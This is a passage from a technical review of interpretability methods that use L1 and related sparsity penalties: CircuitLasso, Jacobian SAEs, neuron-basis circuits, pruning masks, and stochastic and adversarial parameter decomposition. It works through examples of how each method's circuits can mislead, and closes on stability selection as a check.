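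The control is good evidence that the penalty doesn't produce the same sparsity in every network, and that training creates some of the structure that makes this sparsity possible. It can't confirm individual links, because some links in a trained model could still be artefacts of the penalty. Part of the gap might also come from a difference in scale, since resetting the weights can change the size of all the derivatives and therefore how many exceed a fixed threshold. The check that entries had not merely shrunk together tested the effect of the penalty, so it doesn't rule out a difference in scale between the trained and reset networks.

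The penalty also makes linear relationships more common in Jacobian SAEs than in ordinary ones. The 97.7% therefore describes the MLP in coordinates learned partly to make the connections sparse, and doesn't show that the MLP is equally linear in other coordinates.

### Links from recorded activations

Yin, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models*, avoid derivatives altogether. Their method, CircuitLasso, records the activations of a model's components on many prompts and minimises

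‖X − AᵀX‖² + λ‖A‖₁.

X has one row for each component and one column for each prompt, and A holds the weights of the arrows between components. The objective is nearly the same as that of NOTEARS, but CircuitLasso needs no function to rule out loops because it fixes at zero every entry of A that would point from a later component to an earlier one or join two components at the same location. Within a layer, the attention outputs come before the MLP outputs. Because the order is known, the problem splits into one lasso for each location.

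To measure accuracy, Yin and colleagues used InterpBench, a collection of 86 semi-synthetic transformers whose true circuits are known. They tested 16 synthetic tasks and one language task, indirect object identification, in which a model completes sentences like "When Mary and John went to the shop, John gave a drink to". The rival methods are based on interventions. Edge attribution patching (EAP) uses gradients to estimate what would happen if an edge carried the activity from a different prompt. EAP-ig does the same with integrated gradients, which average the gradient over several intermediate activations.

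| Method | Average structural Hamming distance (SHD) | Average runtime |
|---|---|---|
| CircuitLasso | 3.16 | 16.3 seconds |
| EAP-ig | 2.98 | 49.1 seconds |
| EAP | 3.61 | 33.7 seconds |

CircuitLasso was about as accurate as EAP-ig and took a third of the time. A nonlinear version had a slightly lower SHD of 2.84 but took 3.7 times as long as the linear one.

The SHDs are low partly because the circuits are small. The 16 synthetic circuits have between two and eight edges, so a graph with no edges would average an SHD of 3.3. CircuitLasso averaged 2.3, EAP-ig 2.2 and EAP 3.1. On five of the 16 tasks, CircuitLasso did no better than the empty graph. The averages imply that EAP did best on the language task, with an SHD of about 12 compared with about 16 for the other two methods.

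Missed edges made up 81% of CircuitLasso's errors on the synthetic tasks. On average, it found 40% of a circuit's edges, while EAP-ig found 49%. Nine of the circuits have only two edges. CircuitLasso found one edge in seven of these circuits and no edges in the other two.

False edges were much rarer, and all of them came from two tasks on which EAP-ig produced just as many. On this benchmark, an edge that CircuitLasso keeps is usually real, but a missing edge is only weak evidence that there is no connection. Yin and colleagues credit the L1 penalty for the low number of false edges. They also say the penalty removes weak links, whether these come from omitted causes or from real but small effects.

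### What layer order can't settle

Yin and colleagues next applied CircuitLasso to SAE features of GPT-2 small, with 32,768 features in each of its 12 layers. They used 8,551 example sentences from linguistics publications as prompts, each labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. They averaged each feature over the tokens of a sentence and regressed each layer's features on those of the previous layer.

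The resulting graph links a feature for hunger and thirst in layer 11 to a feature for words ending in "-self" in layer 12. Yin and colleagues call this link spurious and suggest that the two concepts often occur in the same sentences. For example, one prompt is "He said that himself was hungry". Averaging over tokens makes such links more likely, because the features for two words can then vary together wherever the words appear in a sentence.

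Layer order rules out an arrow from layer 12 back to layer 11, but it can't show that there should be an arrow at all. Suppose that a property of the sentence, s, has variance 1 and raises both features:

H = s + e₁ and S = s + e₂,

where H is the hunger feature, S is the "-self" feature, and e₁ and e₂ are independent noise. Let e₁ have variance 0.25. The two features then have a covariance of 1, and H has a variance of 1.25. Minimising half the expected squared error plus an L1 penalty with λ = 0.2 gives the arrow from H to S a weight of (1 − 0.2)/1.25 = 0.64. Switching off H would not change S. More prompts would only make the estimate of 0.64 more precise.

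The regression could correct for s if the layer-11 data recorded it, which is possible in principle because the output of one layer contains everything that the next layer receives. But SAE features omit whatever the SAE fails to reconstruct, and averaging discards the positions of the words. Yin and colleagues accept that the assumption of no missing common causes holds only approximately. Even if s were in the data, a lasso could still select a correlated variable in its place.

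Some of the paper's interpretations also mix causes in the world with causes in the model. The paper describes a link from a feature for eating to a later feature for hunger as seemingly anti-causal, because people get hungry before they eat. But a language model can use a mention of a meal to predict a mention of hunger, so the link could be right about the model. A link from hunger to eating matches human behaviour, but that isn't evidence that the hunger feature drives the eating feature in GPT-2.

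Yin and colleagues use the weights to rank links. They warn against treating the weights as exact causal effects, since the regression is a linear approximation of a nonlinear model. When they removed features from GPT-2 itself, their circuits performed about as well as those from an intervention-based method, which supports the choice of features. They tested the links only by setting coefficients to zero in the fitted regression. This test shows which links matter to the regression, but not whether GPT-2 uses them.

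The last step of the graph predicts the linguists' grammaticality labels from the features. With the best λ, its accuracy on test sentences was 72.8%. A much stronger penalty reduced the sum of the absolute coefficients from about 9,258 to 0.5, and accuracy was still 69.1%. The highest-ranked features therefore add little to what a model with coefficients close to zero can predict.

The method did better at removing a known bias. Yin and colleagues trained a sparse classifier to predict people's professions from SAE features of their biographies, using data in which profession and gender were strongly correlated. They found the gender-related features by hand and set them to zero. With features from the 9-billion-parameter model Gemma 2, this gave 81.5% accuracy on balanced data, compared with 70.8% for an ordinary classifier trained on the biased data. Retraining the classifier without those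 features raised accuracy to 96.9%. The features cause the classifier's output by construction, and the experiment used a single layer, so it doesn't validate the links between layers.

### Graphs within one layer

Layer order can't determine the direction of connections between features in the same layer. In *Causal Concept Graphs in LLM Latent Space for Stepwise Reasoning*, Meherab, Mohammad and Feroz (2026) learn a directed graph of features from layer 12 of GPT-2 Medium, using prompts from three reasoning benchmarks.

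Meherab and colleagues first had to make the features sparse. On their data, an SAE with no fixed limit on active features left 92% of them active. An L1 penalty lowers the total activation but doesn't set the number of active features, so they kept only the 13 largest activations out of 256 for each prompt. They also kept an L1 term in the SAE's objective and added another on the matrix of arrows between features. The graphs have between 226 and 260 arrows connecting the 64 most frequently active features.

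These arrows can't show direct causes in the model, because all 64 features are read from the same layer's activations and none is an input to another. The direction of each arrow comes from a linear fit with a penalty on loops, much as in NOTEARS, and could depend on the features' variances.

Meherab and colleagues report a "causal fidelity score" of 5.65, where 1 means chance. The score uses ratios of the effect of removing features with many outgoing arrows to the effect of removing random features. They calculate these effects inside the fitted linear model, without changing GPT-2's activations. As they acknowledge, random features often have no outgoing arrows, so many of the ratios reach the cap of 10. The score shows that well-connected features have more influence in the learned graph, which is weak evidence about the language model.

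### Large weights that do no useful work

Reading connections directly from a model's weights avoids the problem of common causes, but a large weight may have no useful function. *Characterizing interference weights in a tiny language model* (Anthropic, Transformer Circuits Thread, 2026) examines such connections. Interference weights link interpretable parts of a model but are irrelevant or harmful to its behaviour. They arise because the model represents more concepts than it has dimensions.

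For example, if three directions are spread evenly around a plane, moving one unit along any of them also moves half a unit backwards along each of the other two. If each direction stands for a word, raising one word's score lowers the scores of the other two, whether or not that improves the predictions.

The study's model has one layer, 2.9 million parameters and a vocabulary of 4,096 tokens, but its layers communicate through only 256 numbers. The researchers multiplied its matrices together to get the direct link between every pair of tokens, positions, features and outputs. This gave about 331 million "virtual weights". They then measured two properties of a weight:

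- Effectiveness is the estimated change in the model's output probabilities if someone removes the weight.
- Helpfulness is the average increase in prediction error after its removal, so a harmful weight has a negative value.

In the word "ACETYLCHOLINE", for example, the token "E" follows "IN". The largest direct weight from "IN" to any output favours "utions", a token that never follows "IN" in the training data, so whenever that weight has an effect, it makes the predictions worse. It is about a thousandth as effective as the most effective weights from "IN". Ranking the weights by effectiveness moved "utions" down the list and "E" up to second place.

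A weight's size is sometimes a good guide to whether it helps. The largest weights from a feature for Chinese text, for example, are helpful ones that favour Chinese punctuation and parts of Chinese characters. Across the model, though, helpful and harmful weights occur at every size. The most effective weights are overwhelmingly helpful, while moderately effective ones are a mixture.

Soft-thresholding a table of these weights would keep the weight for "utions" before the one for "E", because it selects only by size. Nothing in recorded activations would lead a regression to include a link from "IN" to "utions", because the two never occur together, but the regression can include links that come from a common cause. Jacobian SAEs avoid some of both errors by using derivatives of the real computation, and only for features active on the same token. But a large derivative doesn't show that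 a link improves the model's predictions.

Removing the least effective 70% of the virtual weights raised the prediction error by only 0.01 nats, from about 3.38, and removing 85% raised it by 0.07. Removing the smallest weights instead did much more damage. But the remaining model is hard to interpret. In a random sample, 47.6% of weights had positive average helpfulness, though some of these were too close to zero to be statistically significant. An estimated 2.4% of the weights provide 90% of the total benefit, but that is about 8 million weights, more than the original model has parameters.

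Transformer Circuits Thread concludes that the model is dense in these coordinates but might be sparse in others. Olah, Turner and Conerly (2025) say in *A Toy Model of Interference Weights* that they studied small graphs of individual prompts mainly to avoid interference, which they consider a central obstacle to describing a model's circuits in general.

### Sparse circuits among the model's own neurons

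Researchers often assume that they need an SAE to find small circuits, because single neurons respond to several unrelated concepts. Arora, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested this assumption in *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*. They had Llama 3.1 8B choose a verb that agrees with its subject, such as "are" after "The parents".

They ranked neurons by their estimated influence on the model's choice of verb, kept the top ones as the circuit, and set the rest to their average activity. Faithfulness is the share of the model's preference for the right verb that remains, ideally 1. Completeness is the share that remains when they set the circuit's neurons to their average activity instead, ideally 0.

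Earlier comparisons between SAE features and neurons used the MLP's outputs, which its second matrix produces by mixing the neurons' activations. Arora and colleagues used the activations themselves, which made the circuits about 100 times smaller. They also replaced integrated gradients with RelP, which calculates influence using linear approximations of the model's nonlinear operations. With both changes, circuits of about 200 neurons were nearly perfectly faithful and complete, and about as sparse as circuits of SAE features.

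They suggest that neurons work well because the nonlinear function acts on each one separately, so rotating the coordinates before that function would change what the MLP computes. The MLP's outputs have no special axes, so rotating them changes only how we describe them.

In a second experiment, the model had to name the capital of the state containing Dallas. From 257 influential neurons, Arora and colleagues picked out 23 with meaningful descriptions and sorted them into six groups. When they suppressed the "Texas" group, the model named the capitals of other states. Altering any group except "state" changed the model's top answer. Interventions on the model therefore support most of the labels.

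The edges between neurons were much less sparse. Starting from about 1,000 neurons, the best method needed around 100,000 edges to exceed 80% faithfulness. A behaviour can therefore depend on few neurons but on too many edges between them for anyone to read.

Later work supports the use of neurons. *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1* (Shone and Dunlap, 2026) examines what neurons add to a model's output instead of what activates them. A neuron added two unrelated concepts at once in about 1% or fewer of sampled cases. One neuron in Llama 3.1 8B adds the name "John" both for the password-cracking program John the Ripper and for the author of the fourth Gospel. It looks like a mixture if judged by the topics that activate it, but its effect is the same in both cases.

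Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026) also describe neurons as sparse and predictable units in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*. A summary by the blogger testingthewaters (2026), in *Datasets Determine the Difficulty of Interpretability*, reports that removing the weakest 92% of neuron activations raised the loss by only 2.9%. Cammarata goes further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, with the working hypothesis that researchers misread the early evidence that networks pack unrelated concepts together.

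Arora and colleagues found sparse circuits by ranking neurons, which no dictionary or L1 penalty had shaped, so that sparsity isn't an artefact of either. Neurons also give circuits as small as those built from SAE features for the same task, so small circuits can't show that SAE features, rather than neurons, are the model's real units. Arora and colleagues recommend comparing any new dictionary with neurons. The published comparison for Jacobian SAEs is with ordinary SAEs, so it doesn't show how much sparser their links are than links between neurons.

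The small neuron circuits are compatible with the dense weights in the Anthropic study. Arora and colleagues counted the neurons needed for one narrow task, whereas the Anthropic researchers counted the weights that help on any text in a large collection. If a model used 200 neurons for verb agreement and a different few hundred for each of thousands of other tasks, almost every neuron could matter for some task.

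## Learned masks and causal importance values inside neural networks

Arora and colleagues found their circuits by ranking neurons and keeping the top ones. Other researchers give each part of a trained network a number that controls whether the part stays in, then use an optimiser to keep the network's output close to its target and the sum of the numbers small. The surviving parts look like causes in the model because the search removes parts and measures the effect. But the search also determines which parts are removed together, and that choice can produce a circuit that the full network doesn't use.

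Few of these methods use a plain L1 penalty. Many penalise a smooth substitute for the L0 count, the number of parts kept, so that they can use gradient descent. If the substitute is a sum of numbers between 0 and 1, it is also an L1 penalty on those numbers, as in Draye and colleagues' attention gates. Other methods penalise the sum of |g|ᵖ, where g is a part's mask or importance value and p is a chosen power. At p = 1 this is the L1 penalty, and as p approaches 0 it approaches the L0 count.

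Cao, Sanh and Rush learned masks of this kind by gradient descent in 2021. According to Gao and colleagues, the resulting circuits in ordinary networks were too large to interpret directly. Edge pruning, from Bhaskar and colleagues, masks the connections between parts instead of the parts themselves. Gao and colleagues mask the parts because it is computationally simpler, though they would prefer to prune connections.

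### Small circuits in weight-sparse models

Gao and colleagues began with their weight-sparse Python models, in which each neuron can read from and write to only a few places. This makes a model less likely to spread one concept over many neurons. Training starts with a dense model and lowers the number of non-zero weights over the first half of the run.

They then wrote 20 tasks in which the model chooses between two ways to continue a piece of code. In one, the right continuation of a variable name is ".add" if the variable holds a set and "+=" if it holds a string. For each task, they looked for the smallest circuit with a loss of 0.15, or a typical probability of about 86% for the right answer.

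The search uses the on–off masks described in the first section and trains one parameter for each node. Its penalty is proportional to the number of nodes that are on (the L0 count), so it doesn't shrink the nodes it keeps. An on–off switch has no useful gradient, so the optimiser uses the slope of a smooth curve instead. After the search, Gao and colleagues rescale and shift the circuit's final outputs, because pruned models are often badly calibrated. They say it is unclear whether this step is justified in general.

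At the same task loss, circuits in the sparse models were about 16 times smaller than circuits in dense models that predicted code equally well. When Gao and colleagues fixed every node outside a circuit at its average value, the circuit still did its task, so it was sufficient. When they instead fixed only the circuit's nodes at their averages, performance collapsed, so the circuit was also necessary.

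Gao and colleagues used one circuit to predict errors in the unpruned model, which is better evidence than either test. The circuit determines whether to close one list or two nested ones by averaging an "open bracket" signal over all the preceding text and comparing the result with a threshold. The average falls as a list gets longer, so they expected the model to mistake long nested lists for flat ones. The unpruned model did make this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before a flat list caused the opposite mistake. If the circuit had existed only after pruning, predictions based on it would probably have failed in the unpruned model.

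Gao and colleagues don't consider the circuits fully faithful. A stricter test gives the irrelevant nodes values from other pieces of text instead of their averages, and in early results it was much harder for circuits to pass. Gao and colleagues still defend using averages, arguing that an unnatural state should harm performance much more often than it helps.

A circuit in a sparse model also doesn't explain an ordinary dense one. The sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much computation as dense models of similar ability, so Gao and colleagues don't expect them to replace the largest models. As a first step towards explaining dense models, they trained a sparse model alongside a dense one, with "bridges" that translate each model's activity into the other's. They changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to apply the change to the dense model.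 The dense model's probability of producing a single quotation mark rose steeply, as expected. A similar edit on a second task had a weaker effect.

### Circuits that the full model doesn't use

In February 2026, Drori repeated the work with models trained on simple English stories, using three tasks. In the first, the model chooses "he" or "she" after a clause about a named person. In the second, a simplified form of indirect object identification, it completes sentences such as "when Leo was at the store, Mia urged" with "him" or "her". In the third, it ends a sentence with a full stop or a question mark.

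The main result mostly held up. On the first two tasks, the sparse models had smaller circuits than the dense model at the same loss. On the third, only two of the sparse models had smaller circuits, and the difference was smaller. The circuits also looked interpretable, but Drori found four kinds of mismatch between them and what the full models did.

Drori turned the pronoun task into a nonsense task by changing the right answers to "is" for a male name and "when" for a female name. Pruning found a circuit of about 30 nodes that gave these answers with more than 95% accuracy. The real task needed about 10 nodes for a similar loss, which is somewhat reassuring because the real behaviour was easier to find than the invented one. But finding a small circuit that does a task well clearly doesn't show that the model does the task that way, or at all.

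Removing parts can create a behaviour because parts often have opposing effects. Suppose that, after a male name, six parts add 3, 2, 1, −1, −2 and −3 to the score of "is". Together they have no effect, but a mask that keeps only the first three raises the score by 6. With 30 such parts there are more than a billion possible masks, and the optimiser searches for one that gives the target answers.

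In one pronoun circuit, the full model uses an attention head that attends from the last word to the name. The pruned circuit has no nodes to compute where to attend, so its head attends equally to every word. The circuit still works because the search kept only nodes that respond strongly to names and hardly at all to other words, so an even average carries information only about the name. Drori notes that the original model could not have used this mechanism.

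Pruning can change what a node responds to, because it changes the node's inputs. One node responds negatively to female names in the pruned model but positively to male names in the full model. Another separates questions from statements in the pruned model, but in the full model its activity at the end of a sentence doesn't predict whether the sentence is a question or a statement. A label based on a node's activity in the pruned model may therefore be wrong for the full model.

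**Failure on new prompts.** For the "him" or "her" task, Drori pruned with prompts in which the two names had opposite genders. Two rules then give the same answers:

| First name | Second name | Match the first name | Take the opposite of the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leo | Mia | him | him |
| Leo | Alex (male) | him | her |

The larger sparse model gave the right word an average probability of 0.89 on opposite-gender prompts and 0.81 on same-gender ones, so it must have relied mainly on the first rule. Drori ran the search 100 times with different random starting points, and 77 runs reached the required loss. Many of the circuits from those 77 runs gave the right word a probability near zero on same-gender prompts, because they used the second rule. All the runs had the same settings, so the rule a reader would have seen depended on the random starting point.

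Part of the trouble comes from layer normalisation, which rescales a layer's activity to a standard size. Removing nodes reduces the total activity, so normalisation amplifies the remaining nodes, and a few can have the effect of many. When Drori kept the scales from the full model, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same loss. These circuits also handled same-gender prompts better in the larger model, but worse in a smaller one. Drori tuned the search settings only once per model and task, so this difference could be an accident of tuning.

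Drori concludes that the pruning method is flawed and that researchers shouldn't judge methods only by how small a circuit they find at a given loss. The results provide little evidence about whether weight-sparse training is a good idea. They also don't fully apply to Gao and colleagues' circuits, because Drori removed nodes by setting them to zero, which usually gave smaller circuits. Drori later suspected that replacing nodes with averages would have been more faithful, though this would have taken about 100 nodes for the pronoun task. The last problem is more general. It arose because two rules gave the same answer on every prompt in the search, and a different replacement value wouldn't distinguish them.

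### A stricter search in vision transformers

Zhang (2026), in *Sparse but Not Simpler*, asked whether removing weights from a trained model also simplifies its circuits. Zhang removed 70% or 90% of the weights from vision transformers that sort photographs into 1,000 classes, retrained the models to recover accuracy, and searched for the circuit behind each of 100 classes. The search minimises the error plus λΣσ(mᵢ), where mᵢ is the mask parameter of node i and σ is the logistic function. The sum is both a smooth count of nodes and the L1 norm of the values σ(mᵢ), though the masks themselves are on or off.

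Three precautions address problems like those that Drori found:

- The circuit has to reproduce the model's own decisions, including its mistakes, instead of the correct labels.
- Layer normalisation can't amplify the remaining nodes by more than it would in the full model.
- Zhang compares circuits only after trimming them to agree equally well with their models.

The trained circuits agreed with their models on about 90% of test images, compared with at most 68% for random circuits of the same size. In the original model, the average class circuit contained 15.0% of the 74,160 nodes. In the four models pruned by the main method, circuits were 0.57 to 0.84 percentage points larger. Retraining alone explains part of the increase. In a separate comparison, retraining without pruning added 0.24 points, and pruning to 70% added another 0.58.

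Without the limit on amplification, circuits from the dense and 70% pruned models lost far more accuracy in reproducing their models than those from the 90% pruned models, which made pruned circuits look smaller. The replacement values also matter, because pruned models are more sensitive to having nodes set to their averages, which could enlarge their circuits. In a test on 20 classes, when Zhang used activity from other images instead, one of the 90% pruned models no longer had clearly larger circuits, but no setting made the circuits clearly smaller.

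How much pruning shrinks circuits depends on what one counts. Circuits in the 70% and 90% pruned models had about 3 and 9 times fewer weights than those in the original model. But removing 70% or 90% of the weights at random would be expected to reduce the number of weights among any fixed set of nodes by factors of 3.3 and 10, so this reduction isn't evidence of simpler decisions.

The same caution applies to the 16-fold difference that Gao and colleagues found, because they also count connections, and a sparse model has few connections between any given set of nodes. The counting method can't explain all of that difference, since Drori counted nodes and still found smaller circuits on two tasks. A model that is sparse during training can also learn to arrange its computation around the few available connections, while Zhang's models trained with all of theirs.

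Zhang also pruned a model without retraining it, then restored some of the removed weights. Restoring weights inside a class's own circuit reversed most of the damage to that class, far more than restoring the same number elsewhere. This is good evidence that a class depends on its circuit, even though pruning didn't make the circuit smaller.

### Removing one weight at a time

A search over masks can assemble a new mechanism because it removes many parts at once. *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable* describes a test without such a search. The researchers set a single weight to zero, found the places in a text where the model's predictions changed most, and had a language model write short Python functions describing those places. One function picks out the words "import" and "from".

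They scored each function with two further interventions. A weight passes if restoring it only where the function applies recovers at least 75% of the lost accuracy, and restoring it only where the function doesn't apply recovers at most 25%. The function must apply to at most half of all positions, because one that always applied would pass without describing anything.

The table shows the share of non-zero weights that passed, first on the text used to write the functions and then reliably across ten new samples:

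| Model | Original text | New samples |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse, Python code (Gao and colleagues' model) | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse, simple stories (Drori's model) | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense, simple stories (Drori's model) | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Dense, general text (Pythia-70m) | 12.0% | 0.4% |

The new samples made the most difference for the dense models, where nearly all the apparent successes disappeared. The two story models have the same architecture, so the difference between them is good evidence that weight-sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. The absolute rates are less certain because they varied by up to about 30 percentage points depending on which language model wrote the functions, but the order of the four models stayed the same.

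Even in the best case, 85% of the non-zero weights had no reliable description. Some of these may have a simple role that a short function of nearby words can't express. A function also shows only where a weight matters, not what it does there.

In one sparse model, a neuron that responds to numbers has nine non-zero input weights. The functions for these weights distinguish one-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers, among other cases. Someone who looked only at the neuron would describe it as a number detector and miss these distinctions.

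### Parts that cancel

Testing one part at a time can miss parts that substitute for each other, like the two words in the spam-filter example. Removing those parts together shows that they matter, but joint removal can also hide parts whose effects cancel out.

Suppose three parts contribute to a token's score on one prompt. Part A adds 3, part B subtracts 3 and part C adds 1.

| Parts that stay in | Score |
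|---|---|
| A, B and C (the full model) | 1 |
| C | 1 |
| A and C | 4 |
| B and C | −2 |

An on–off search with any penalty on size keeps only C, which reproduces the score exactly, and assigns zeros to A and B. But removing A alone changes the score by 3, while removing C alone changes it by only 1. A and B are both causes in the model. Their zeros are artefacts of the penalty, and they appear because the search only has to find one set of removals that preserves the output.

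A stricter rule would count a part as unnecessary only if the output stays the same under every combination of removals among the unnecessary parts, including partial ones. Under this rule, A and B are both necessary, because removing either one alone changes the score. Removing only B, for example, would raise it to 4.

### Causal importance values

Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey (2025), in *Stochastic Parameter Decomposition*, turned this rule into a training method, SPD. It divides up a network's weights instead of its activity:

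1. Write each weight matrix as a sum of simple matrices, called subcomponents. Each one reads activity along one direction and writes along another.
2. For every input, have small networks predict each subcomponent's causal importance g. A value of 0 means that any amount of it is removable, and 1 means that all of it has to stay.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a random number between g and 1, and run the network.
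4. Train the subcomponents and the predictors so that the output matches the original network's, the subcomponents add up to the original weights, and the sum of |g|ᵖ is small.

The importance values set only the lower limit of the random numbers, so a part with g = 0 sometimes stays whole and sometimes almost disappears, in changing combinations with the other parts.

In the three-part example, keep C whole and give A and B the same importance g. The average squared error in the score is then 1.5(1 − g)². With an L1 penalty of λ = 0.3, the total is

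1.5(1 − g)² + 0.6g,

which is lowest at g = 0.8. The method now reports both cancelling parts, where the on–off search reported neither. Their importance is 0.8 instead of 1 because of shrinkage. At λ = 1.5 or more, both values fall to zero and the cancelling parts disappear again, so random removal protects against this mistake only if the penalty is weak enough.

This shrinkage does less harm than shrinking the weights, because an importance of 0.8 allows anywhere from none to a fifth of a part to be removed. In four toy networks, the average size of the subcomponents was within about 3% of the true size. In two of these networks, an earlier method by some of the same researchers, attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), made them about 10% too small.

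Bushnaq and colleagues used p = 1, the L1 penalty, only in their smallest toy networks, and p = 2 in the others. A squared penalty would be a poor choice for an SAE because it would penalize two activations of 0.5 less than one activation of 1. The researchers argue that it works for causal importance values because splitting a needed part in two produces two needed parts, each with an importance near 1, which raises the penalty.

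The power can still decide what the explanation looks like when parts duplicate each other. Suppose that two identical parts feed an output that reaches its maximum as soon as their multipliers add up to 1. The output is then safe in both of the cases below, and only the penalty separates them:

| Power p | One part at 1, the other at 0 | Both parts at 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 1 | 0.5 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 |
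| 0.4 | 1 | 1.52 |

A squared penalty is lowest when the importance is shared equally among the parts, while an L1 penalty is the same however the importance is divided. A penalty with p = 0.4 is lowest when only one part is listed as important, but nothing in the network determines which part that is.

The toy networks also show what happens when λ is too low or too high. One has to compute 100 separate functions with only 50 neurons. With a well-chosen penalty, SPD divided the weights entering the neurons into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, while the weights leaving the neurons behaved as a single block that the network uses for every function. With too weak a penalty, several subcomponents counted as important for the same function. With too strong a penalty, the importance values shrank far below 1, the output error rose, and the single block broke into roughly one piece for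 each function.

Those pieces are artefacts of the penalty, but they can look like a discovery because a separate output mechanism for each function is easier to read than one shared block. APD, which fixes the number of active parts in advance, had produced about 100 such pieces. Bushnaq and colleagues think this was a mistake caused by a poor choice of the number of active parts. They could recognise the mistake because they knew how the toy network worked, which nobody does for a language model.

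### Adversarial removal in a language model

Random removals rarely include the worst combination. In the three-part example, the worst case removes as much of B as possible and leaves A whole, which gives a squared error of 9(1 − g)², six times the random average. Training against that case raises the importance of A and B from 0.8 to about 0.97 at the same λ. The two parts then disappear when λ reaches 9 instead of 1.5.

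In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) added a second optimiser to SPD and called the result adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD). While the main training lowers the output error, the second optimiser adjusts the removals to raise it. They found that, without the second optimiser, some removals of supposedly unimportant parts made the output worse than random guessing.

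They give an extreme example of what the stricter test is meant to exclude: a description with a separate part for every training example, each built to reproduce the right output when all the other parts are absent. Only one part would count as important on any example, so the description would be as sparse as possible, but it would be a lookup table that reveals nothing about how the network works. The parts fail when some of the others stay in, because they interfere with one another.

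VPD steadily lowers the power p in its penalty during training, from 2.0, which is easier to optimise, to 0.4, which is closer to counting nonzero values. The penalty is L1 when p reaches 1, five-eighths of the way through the 400,000 steps.

A second penalty discourages subcomponents that are important very often. Suppose one subcomponent combines two unrelated mechanisms, each needed on 256 tokens in a batch and never on the same token. Splitting it in two doesn't change the first penalty, because one subcomponent is important on each of the 512 tokens either way. The second penalty multiplies each subcomponent's total by the logarithm of how often it is needed, so the split lowers this penalty by about 11%. Bushnaq and colleagues say they have no principled measure of a subcomponent's simplicity and aren't confident that this penalty is the best choice.

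They applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. It divided 24 weight matrices into 9,972 subcomponents in active use, of which 205 were important at an average position in a text. These are the model's prediction losses with different subcomponents in place:

| Version of the model | Loss |
|---|---|
| Original | 2.71 |
| All subcomponents | 2.72 |
| Unimportant ones partly removed at random | 2.84 |
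| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 |

The last figure matches the original model's performance after about 12% of its training, so the short list leaves out much of what the model uses. Training directly on this figure would make it almost perfect, but Bushnaq and colleagues chose not to, because the optimiser could then improve it by exploiting combinations that work only when everything else is absent.

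They then tested the finished decomposition against fresh opponents. An opponent could remove only unimportant parts, and it had to use the same choice for all 128 passages in a batch. The table shows how far the altered model's predictions diverged from the original's, where 0 means that they were identical:

| Steps taken by the opponent | Divergence |
|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 |
| 40 | 1.35 |
| 80 | 3.84 |
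| 160 | 25.26 |
| 320 | 40.22 |

For comparison, guessing evenly among the model's 50,277 tokens would give a divergence of at most 10.8. With enough steps, an opponent can therefore ruin the predictions without changing any part on the important list, so the list is incomplete by the strict rule.

Bushnaq and colleagues don't think a good decomposition should pass the strict rule in full. Because of interference, even unused parts add a little noise to the output. Suppose 10,000 unused parts each move a score up or down by 0.01 at random. Their combined effect is typically about 1, but an opponent who removes every part that lowers the score can push it up by about 50. Counting all 10,000 parts as important would satisfy the rule but make the description useless for almost any purpose. Forcing the opponent to make the same choice for a whole batch is meant to limit this effect, since the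 noise differs from one passage to the next.

They say they don't know how much resistance is enough, but suggest that a decomposition should withstand the removals someone might realistically make when studying or editing the model. They also say that theirs is less robust than they would like, that much better should be possible, and that it may not be robust enough to combine explanations of single examples into an account of the whole model. The collapse between 80 and 160 steps could come from accumulated noise, from real mechanisms missing from the list, or from both, and the divergence figures aren't enough to tell which. The 205 is therefore best read as the number of parts that mattered under one penalty and one fairly weak opponent.

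Some individual parts have better support. Bushnaq and colleagues found several that respond almost only to the start of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)". They edited one part's contribution to the model's activity to favour the letter "o". The model then tended to complete emoticons as surprised faces, with limited effects elsewhere. Conventional fine-tuning on 947 examples did this better, and the researchers chose the task because the parts involved looked unusually separate. Still, the edit changed the original model's behaviour in the way they would expect from their interpretation of the part.

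A final example compares the two kinds of search on the same model. After the text "< u , v", the model gives a closing angle bracket a probability of 0.547. When Bushnaq and colleagues used the importance values directly as masks, as in ordinary pruning, 14 subcomponents were enough to predict the bracket. Those 14 failed completely when an opponent chose which of the other subcomponents to remove. A search that included an opponent kept 162 subcomponents for the simpler task of predicting the bracket directly after "u".

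The small graph did contain real causes. Removing two of its subcomponents from the original model lowered the bracket's probability from 0.547 to 0.046, and the model's predictions shifted toward other closing marks. Bushnaq and colleagues conclude that the 14 parts highlight some core pathways but give a very incomplete account of the computation.

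## Testing whether a sparse explanation is right

A sparse explanation can pass one test and fail another. Bushnaq and colleagues used an adversary to check whether a short list of parts leaves out others that matter. Other tests check whether a new sample would give a similar list, whether the method would produce a similar list from noise, and whether changing the listed items changes the outcome.

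### Refitting on subsamples

If the support changes when nothing relevant has changed, it is a poor guide to causes. An analyst can check this by varying the sample, the random seed, the units and λ. In *Decodability is Not Causality*, Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) varied the strength of regularisation in a logistic regression trained on a language model's activations. Training accuracy stayed between 98% and 100%, but the 30 features with the largest weights changed. Their overlap with the unregularised model's top 30 (features in both lists divided by features in either) was 0.62 with weak regularisation and 0.07 with strong.

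Meinshausen and Bühlmann (2008), in *Stability Selection*, turned this kind of check into a selection rule:

1. Draw a random half of the observations and run the lasso over a chosen range of λ.
2. Repeat this about 100 times and record how often each variable enters the support at each λ.
3. Keep the variables whose highest frequency reaches a threshold π, usually between 0.6 and 0.9.

If V is the number of irrelevant variables kept, then under two assumptions

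E(V) ≤ q² / ((2π − 1)p),

where p is the number of variables and q is the average number that enter on one half of the data. With 1,000 variables, π = 0.9 and q = 28, the bound is about 1. An analyst can therefore choose the error limit first and derive q from it. *Data-Adaptive Automatic Threshold Calibration for Stability Selection* (2025) instead estimates π from the data.

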